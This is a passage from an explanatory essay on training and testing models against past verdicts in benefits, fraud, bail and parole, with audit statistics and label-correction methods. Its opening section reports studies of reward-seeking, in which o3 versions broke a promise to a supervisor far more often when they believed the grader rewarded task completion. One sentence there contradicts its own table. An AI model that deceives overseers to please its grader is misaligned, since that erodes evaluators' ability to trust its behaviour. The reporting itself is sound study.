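Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers. The grader's score takes the place of the verdict in ordinary training. A model might learn to do the task well or to do whatever the grader seems to reward. Its scores will be the same in either case as long as both lead to the same answers.

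*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models were seeking reward by changing what they believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy of each version on documents saying the reverse.

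Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

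The late version kept its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but only 9 percent of the time when it believed that the leadership did. The higher rate was close to the model's rate before it was trained on any of the documents, so the main change was the drop to 9 percent. An evaluator who saw only the copy with the higher rate could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

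The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and that learning from the invented documents may have altered the models in other ways.

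No court or agency took part in the experiment, but the risk would arise if an agency rewarded a model whenever a supervisor approved its draft decision. The model could learn which findings supervisors tend to approve. Unlike a model that copies old verdicts, it could also learn to present weak findings persuasively, because presentation affects approval.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to use this sensitivity by telling a model during training how reliable its evaluator was. The model checked users' answers to one-digit additions, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. For the test, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a kind the model had never trained with.

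The model then accepted 22 percent of wrong answers, compared with 48 percent after ordinary training. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. To use it on verdicts, a developer would have to know which officials were unreliable and in what way, and developers usually lack that information.

### Language models in the judge's seat

Other researchers give a language model a case and compare its decision with a human one. These experiments test whether a general-purpose model decides as officials do. They don't test whether the model copies the officials' decisions, because it has usually had no special training on them.

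Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, in four versions that varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, the opposite of the judges. Law students in the earlier experiment had behaved more like GPT-4o. Rewording the model's instructions did not make it act like the judges.

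GPT-4o would do badly here if quality were measured by agreement with judges. Yet many people would say that an appeal court should follow precedent whether or not it likes the defendant. Others would reply that experienced judges notice, partly through sympathy, when a rule produces an unjust result. The experiment shows what influenced each decision, which is more informative than a rate of agreement, but it can't establish which influences are proper.

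Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges rather than reproduce everything they do. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in a later lecture that language models are unlikely to replace judges soon.

*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) evaluated recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini by their agreement with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. This method can show whether a model is harsher than officials or treats some offences differently, but not whether its recommendations are better.

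Suppose that each of 150 cases has a right answer, that officials found it in 120, and that a model agrees with the officials in 120. The model is right in all 150 if the 30 disagreements are the cases the officials got wrong, but in only 90 if they are all cases the officials got right. An 80 percent agreement rate is therefore compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. Court-prediction benchmarks have the same limitation.

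### From test questions to case files

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They say a model must give consistent results, and those results must measure what the court needs to know. Agreement among repeated runs would help with the first requirement but not the second, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

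The weak-supervisor experiments come closer to meeting the second requirement because their tasks are simple enough to have answer keys. An addition problem has one answer, and a computer can check the best move in a chess puzzle. In a trial, however, witnesses contradict each other, evidence goes missing, and the verdict may depend on whether someone acted reasonably. Preferences between chatbot answers are less clear-cut than arithmetic or chess, but the "correct" labels for them are themselves human judgments.

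Pretraining also helps with some errors in adjudication much more than others. A language model that has read a benefit statute may be able to tell that an official wrongly counted a loan as income, even if hundreds of past decisions contain the same mistake. It can't have learned from general text whether two particular children lived with their aunt for five months or eight. If the file contains school records that the official overlooked, the model might still find the answer. But if the only evidence is an unanswered letter, better training can't bring out the answer, because the model doesn't know where the children lived.

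## Methods for training and testing against the truth

An investigator could still find out where those children lived, perhaps by asking their school. An agency can't do that for every case in its archive, so it has to choose which cases to check or find a less laborious way to estimate how many of its old labels are wrong.

### Investigating cases at random

The most direct method is to pick decided cases at random, investigate each one in full and compare the findings with the original labels. Everyone has a known chance of selection, so the results also cover people nobody suspected. Developers can test a model on the findings, or train on them if there are enough. The method assumes that a full investigation finds the truth, and it is expensive, as the IRS's research audits show. The agency still uses these audits, and not audits of suspicious returns, to train one of its selection models,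 the Discriminant Function System (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

Henderson and colleagues also measured what an agency gives up by choosing returns to audit at random. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population with known answers. Each year a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the audit results a year later. It also had to estimate the average amount that all taxpayers had underreported.

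| How the program chose returns | Tax found | Audits finding under $200 | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

The weighted lottery gives riskier returns a better chance of selection without excluding the others. Analysts then weight each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 returns. The lottery raised almost as much money as picking the highest predictions, and its estimates were right on average. But any single estimate could be far off, because a few returns with small chances of selection counted heavily.

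A model can make each audit more informative. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way of doing this for checks on AI systems, and the arithmetic is the same for a benefit office:

*estimated rate = average of [m + (R/φ)(Y − m)]*

Here *m* is the model's prediction for a case, *φ* is the chance that auditors check it, *R* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and *Y* is what they find. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent risk for each of 1,000 claimants. Auditors check 100 of them at random and find 20 rule-breakers instead of the predicted 30. Each checked case represents ten, so the shortfall of 10 counts as 100, and the estimate drops from 300 rule-breakers to 200. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the office sets each case's chance of an audit in advance and never uses a case's own audit to train the model that predicts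 it.

### Correcting the recorded rate

Once an office knows its error rates, it can work backwards from its verdicts. The earlier formula for the verdict rate, solved for the true rate, gives:

*true rate = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)*

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same expression for AI graders and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If an office finds fraud in 30 percent of cases, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.15, the true rate is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20 percent. If the false positive rate is really 0.10, the true rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25 percent.

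| False positive rate | True rate | Correct findings per 1,000 cases | False findings per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.0% | 225 | 75 |
| 0.13 | 22.1% | 199 | 101 |
| 0.15 | 20.0% | 180 | 120 |
| 0.17 | 17.8% | 160 | 140 |

To estimate *f* to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence, the office needs about 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85/0.02², or 1,225, audits of honest people. Because it can't tell in advance who is honest, it has to audit people at random, about 1,530 of them if 80 percent are honest. That sample would also contain about 306 rule-breakers, enough to estimate *s* to within 3.4 points. An error of that size in *s* changes the estimated true rate by only about one point.

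The same 1,530 audits would also give the true rate directly, to within two points, without the formula. The formula is useful when an office applies its error rates to cases it hasn't audited, such as next year's, but the office must then assume that the rates haven't changed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) extends this assumption to a new kind of case. The paper measured the error rates of GPT-5.4, a language model, on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then used those rates to correct the model's results for 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between two human reviewers, which were missing from the checked sample. It calls the assumption plausible but untested.

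If error rates differ between groups, each group needs its own sample of audits. An office that wanted the same precision for each of ten groups would need about 15,000 audits, roughly as many as the IRS's whole research programme carries out in a year.

The formula can also give impossible or unstable results. If the observed rate is 12 percent and *f* is 0.15, the "true rate" is minus 4 percent. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out this problem in medical screening. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together. With a sensitivity of 0.40, a false positive rate of 0.25 and an observed rate of 28 percent, the estimated true rate is 20 percent, but changing *f* by up to two percentage points either way gives estimates from 8 to 29 percent.

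The frequency of rare conduct is especially hard to estimate. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the test's false positive rate generally affected bias more than its sensitivity did. When at most 5 percent of people had antibodies and the false positive rate was 5 percent or more, the corrected estimates were too high, mostly because the researchers had replaced estimates below zero with zero. A fraud office with few real frauds could overestimate fraud in the same way.

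Even a perfect correction fixes only the total count. It shows that 120 of the 300 fraud findings are false but not which ones, so a developer can't use it to repair individual labels.

### Investigating people nobody suspects

About 1,225 of the 1,530 people in that sample would have done nothing wrong. Critics of random tax audits object to this burden on honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues add that audits which find nothing can seem unfair and may make people less compliant afterwards.

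Targeted investigations burden honest people too. In the tax simulation, more than a third of the best-targeted audits found almost nothing. Random selection at least spreads the burden evenly, and being selected is not an accusation. If the office never measures its errors, it may keep marking 120 honest people in every thousand as frauds without finding out.

There is a good case for random checks when they are mild. An office can tell people that a lottery picked them, keep paying their benefits during the check and compensate them for their time. But mild checks miss things, and the home visits and bank records that would improve the labels also make an investigation intrusive. Bail is harder because no court could justify jailing people at random to improve its data. A court could only release at random some defendants whom judges would narrowly have detained, and the public would then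 bear part of the risk.

The Improper Payments Information Act of 2002 and its later amendments already require many American federal agencies to do something close to this, by estimating how much they pay out wrongly. In its 2018 guidance, the White House's Office of Management and Budget asked for statistically valid estimates with a margin of error of three percentage points or better. For an error rate around 20 percent, that takes roughly 680 randomly chosen cases if each counts equally. The office's 2021 guidance gave agencies more discretion over their methods.

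These duties require an agency to estimate a total, and it can fulfil them while training a model on labels that nobody has checked. But an agency that has made the estimate already has a random sample of investigated cases, and comparing a model's scores with that sample would take very little extra work.

### Deciding old cases again

A less intrusive method is to review closed cases without contacting the claimants. The office draws the cases at random, removes the verdict and anything an official wrote to justify it, and gives the rest of each file to several qualified people. Each person decides separately, and the office records their answers before they confer. The main drawback is how much time this takes from skilled people.

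A model that disagrees with a recorded verdict may be right, and a developer who tests it only against the record will not find out. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a small example from outside adjudication. The study used Qwen, a language model, to label LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. Judged against the field that employers had filled in, the model seemed to call too many jobs remote. Human readers then read adverts blind and reconciled their answers. By their reading, most of the adverts the model had seemed to mislabel were for remote jobs.

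The method assumes that the file contains enough evidence and that the panel doesn't share the first official's mistakes. Agreement within the panel can't confirm the second assumption. Two panellists who are each independently wrong in 10 percent of cases will agree on 82 percent of cases. If they are wrong about the same cases, they will agree on every case and still be wrong in 10 percent.

The panel is also limited by its reliance on the first official's file. If the official never asked for the school records, the panel won't see them either, and if the official disbelieved the claimant, the official's notes probably reflect that in many small ways. A panel is therefore best at catching misapplied rules, such as a loan counted as income. When the question is whether someone acted reasonably, the panel's answer is a second opinion, though it may be a more careful one.

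### Appeals and exonerations

Courts and tribunals already correct some decisions on appeal. A developer can look up the overturned decisions, exclude those reversed on purely procedural grounds, and change the labels on the rest. This takes little work, and the corrected labels often rest on more evidence than the originals.

Most wrong decisions are never corrected. Appeal courts often upheld the convictions of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. People also can't easily appeal a decision they don't understand. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight prediction systems, and none seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a result. For example, COMPAS has produced wrong scores from inaccurate criminal histories, yet defendants cannot challenge the information it uses.

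Correcting only the denials that were overturned on appeal can create a bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 100 who were wrongly denied a benefit. Most people in the first group have lawyers, so 40 of the 100 appeal and 30 win. In the second group, 5 appeal and 3 win. After the developer corrects the labels of those who won, 70 errors remain in the first group and 97 in the second. A model trained on these labels will learn that people in the second group are less often entitled to the benefit.

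Overturned cases are more useful for testing. A developer can give a model the evidence as it stood at the original trial and see whether it repeats the mistake. The test also needs well-confirmed convictions, because otherwise a model that acquits everyone would pass. The test can reveal a weakness, such as giving confessions too much weight, but not how often that weakness matters.

### Cases on which officials agree

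The proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to trust experts where they almost always agree costs even less, because it needs no new decisions. It doesn't discard the remaining cases. In the child protection data it worked like this:

1. The researchers used their decision model to estimate the chance that a worker would send each call for investigation.
2. They picked out calls for which the model put that chance below 5 percent.
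3. They labelled those calls as negative and added them to the calls with known outcomes.

The resulting model gave lower risk scores to calls that workers would confidently have screened out. Its overall measured accuracy on the real data hardly changed, probably because workers were that confident about only a few calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that workers will trust a tool more if it doesn't contradict them in cases they find obvious.

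Only one worker decides each call, so the researchers can't observe agreement directly and instead infer it from how workers treated similar calls. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops this approach further. In its simulations, the approach held up under many kinds of shared bias but failed when bias was why experts nearly all agreed.

Such errors survive because they produce the consistent decisions that the method selects for. If officials reject 98 percent of claims supported by foreign bank statements, and half of the rejected claims are valid, the model of their decisions still gives these claims a 2 percent chance of approval. That is below the cut-off, so every rejected claim enters the data as invalid. This step replaces outcomes the developer knew were missing with labels that look like the most reliable in the data, though half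 of them are wrong. The method leaves out claims on which officials split 60 to 40, where random mistakes are easier to find.

Auditing a sample of the agreed cases would make the method much safer. If investigators check 100 at random and confirm them all, the error rate among agreed cases is probably below 3 percent. If they find ten mistakes, the developer should stop treating agreement as proof.

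### Modelling the error

Statisticians can also fit a model that includes how they think the labels went wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) tries this on diabetes. The labels recorded whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease, and an earlier study had estimated that 29 percent of uninsured Americans with diabetes had no diagnosis, compared with 16 percent of insured ones. If 10 percent of both groups had diabetes, doctors would have diagnosed 7.1 percent of the uninsured and 8.4 percent of the insured, and a model trained on diagnoses would rate uninsured people as healthier.

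Their model gives each person a hidden severity, *u*, that depends on features such as age. A person has diabetes if *u* is above zero, but gets a diagnosis only if

*u ≥ t(insurance) + e*

where *t* is a threshold that is higher for people without insurance and *e* is a small personal difference, such as reluctance to see a doctor. Fitting the model to the diagnoses gives an estimate of *u*, and so of the disease itself. Its predictions matched the true rates for both groups better than ordinary models did.

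The thresholds can't come from the diagnoses, so Mikhaeil and colleagues took them from outside research, which exists because surveys have measured blood sugar in people with and without a diagnosis. The researchers also assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis. In a second test, on simulated arrests, their model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated crimes, but they had centred its key assumptions on the correct values, and its accuracy fell when they used wrong ones. Nobody knows the correct values for real crime, and they conclude that predicting it from arrests is "always skewed by our prior assumptions about crime".

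The approach costs little but requires detailed knowledge of the errors in past decisions. Its advantage is that its assumptions are explicit, whereas ordinary training in effect relies on an unstated assumption that the errors have no pattern. A benefit office could run its model with several plausible false positive rates and see which claimants' scores change.

Chang and Wiens's 2024 method deals with records that count unexamined people as negative. It trains one model on tested patients and another to predict whom doctors test. It then replaces each untested patient's "healthy" label with an estimated probability of illness, retrains, and repeats until the estimates settle. During retraining, it lowers the estimates for untested patients of the types doctors often test, to offset the extra diagnoses that frequent testing produces.

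In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of patients, and tested one group twice as often as the other. The method reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for training on the recorded labels. Training only on tested patients gave 0.815, but performance differed more between the groups. On hospital data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the method scored 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels. The researchers simulated the testing decisions there too, because doctors had actually tested about 90 percent of the patients.

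The method can't learn about kinds of people whom nobody ever tests. It also assumes that every test result is correct. The comparison with adjudication fails here because a fraud investigation ends in an official's finding, whereas the result of a blood culture doesn't depend much on what the doctor thinks of the patient. If applied to Rotterdam's files, the method might find some frauds that the city missed by not looking, but it would still treat as fraudulent every honest person whom investigators had wrongly marked.

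### Records the institution does not control

The last method, which the blood tests also illustrate, is to compare scores with evidence that someone else collected for another reason. Allegheny County's developers did this with hospital records of injuries. A benefit office could check its findings about undeclared work against employers' payroll reports, or its findings about where a child lived against school registers.

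A good outside source would contain the same entry whatever the institution had decided. A payroll record passes this test. A later arrest may not, if police watch people more closely after a conviction. Health costs pass it but, as noted earlier, are a poor measure of illness. Wang and colleagues list a commercial tool, ImpactPro, that relies on health costs.

Outside evidence can reveal what every official has missed. Wang and colleagues describe medical images with signs of disease that machines can detect but experts can't. Experts label those images healthy, so a model trained on their labels learns to ignore the signs. A model trained on how the disease later developed can learn to use them.

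Linking school, payroll and welfare files raises problems of access and privacy, since it gives the state a much fuller picture of people's lives. Every source also has gaps. Payroll data leave out cash wages, and a school register shows only where a parent said the child lived. If the people missing from the payroll are also the people investigators tend to miss, the payroll data will agree with the investigators' findings even where both are wrong.

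### When the checkers are wrong too

Auditors and panels also produce verdicts, so these methods only replace one official's opinion with another's. The effect on the numbers depends on whether the auditors' or panels' mistakes overlap with those of the original officials.

The office in this example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and the true fraud rate is 20 percent. Its auditors have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If their mistakes are unrelated to the office's, they will record fraud in 23 percent of cases. Measured against their findings, the office appears to have a sensitivity of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.16, so it looks worse than it is. With those figures, the correction formula estimates the fraud rate at 23 percent instead of 20, because it can only recover the rate the auditors would record.

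Mistakes that auditors share with the office do more damage than other mistakes because they hide the office's errors. If the auditors repeat every false finding the office made, the office's measured false positive rate is zero. An agency should therefore worry most about auditors who trained in the same office, read the first official's notes or rely on the same rule of thumb about foreign documents.

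No check avoids this problem completely, but some verdicts deserve more trust than others. An auditor who sees the bank records, doesn't know the first decision and has no savings target to meet is more likely to be right than an official who decided the case in ten minutes. The agency can also audit some of the audits. The IRS already adjusts its estimates for differences in how thoroughly auditors look and for income that audits rarely find. Each such improvement should bring the labels closer to the truth when the dispute is about facts, but checkers may still disagree about what counts as reasonable, even with better evidence.

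### Doing without predictions

Wang and colleagues think that agencies should often not use such models at all. Their target is "predictive optimization", by which they mean using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then deciding about that person on the strength of the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool. They make seven objections:

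- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student whom a model expects to drop out may be moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't help.
- The recorded target differs from what the agency cares about.
- The training data come from different people or places. In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so courts detain too many people.
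- Individual lives are hard to predict. One model with two features did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137.
- Groups with different recorded rates will have different error rates under any well-calibrated score, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the causes.
- Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes staff and explanations, which uses up the promised savings.
- People adapt. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment, and anyone can work out the better answer.

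Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence that every objection applied to all eight systems, and conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. Campaigners now have to show that a tool does harm. Wang and colleagues would instead require the agency to answer 27 questions before using it. Their alternatives include published rules based on categories, and partial lotteries, which choose at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a lottery may be wrong for bail, where equal treatment matters more.

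Models trained on past verdicts mostly fall outside this definition because they imitate a judgment instead of predicting an event. Wang and colleagues discuss such models in one paragraph, where they argue that the models inherit every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency.

Defenders of these tools usually reply that officials also make predictions, and no better ones. A judge who detains someone as dangerous is making a forecast with no stated target and no measured error rate. *Man and machine* finds that human predictions are sometimes as accurate and fair as those of algorithms and sometimes less so. In one experiment, people with little or no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Critics conclude that the tool adds nothing, while defenders point out that the humans did no better. Neither conclusion transfers easily to a courtroom, where judges work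 from police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments, which are much noisier than the information in the experiments where people do best.

The reply is a good argument against assuming that decisions would be fair without a model, but it doesn't justify using one, because unaided judgment isn't the only alternative. Liu and colleagues, who include all four critics, ask what the agency would have done without the model, and the answer is often a simple rule. Wang and colleagues cite research in which short formulas that a clerk could calculate by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. A claimant can also read such a formula and dispute it.

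Liu and colleagues would judge a tool by what changes after an agency adopts it, and the results so far are mixed. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that using data to advise students raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested little or no benefit. New Jersey's jails have held 67 percent fewer people awaiting trial since the state introduced risk scores in 2017, but it introduced them alongside wider bail reforms, so how much the scores contributed to the fall is unknown.

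Some of the seven objections are weaker for decisions about the past, where investigators can still check the facts. A benefit office can therefore run the comparison that the critics want. It could assign some cases to the model, some to a simple rule and some to staff, then have auditors investigate a random sample from each group without knowing how each case was decided.
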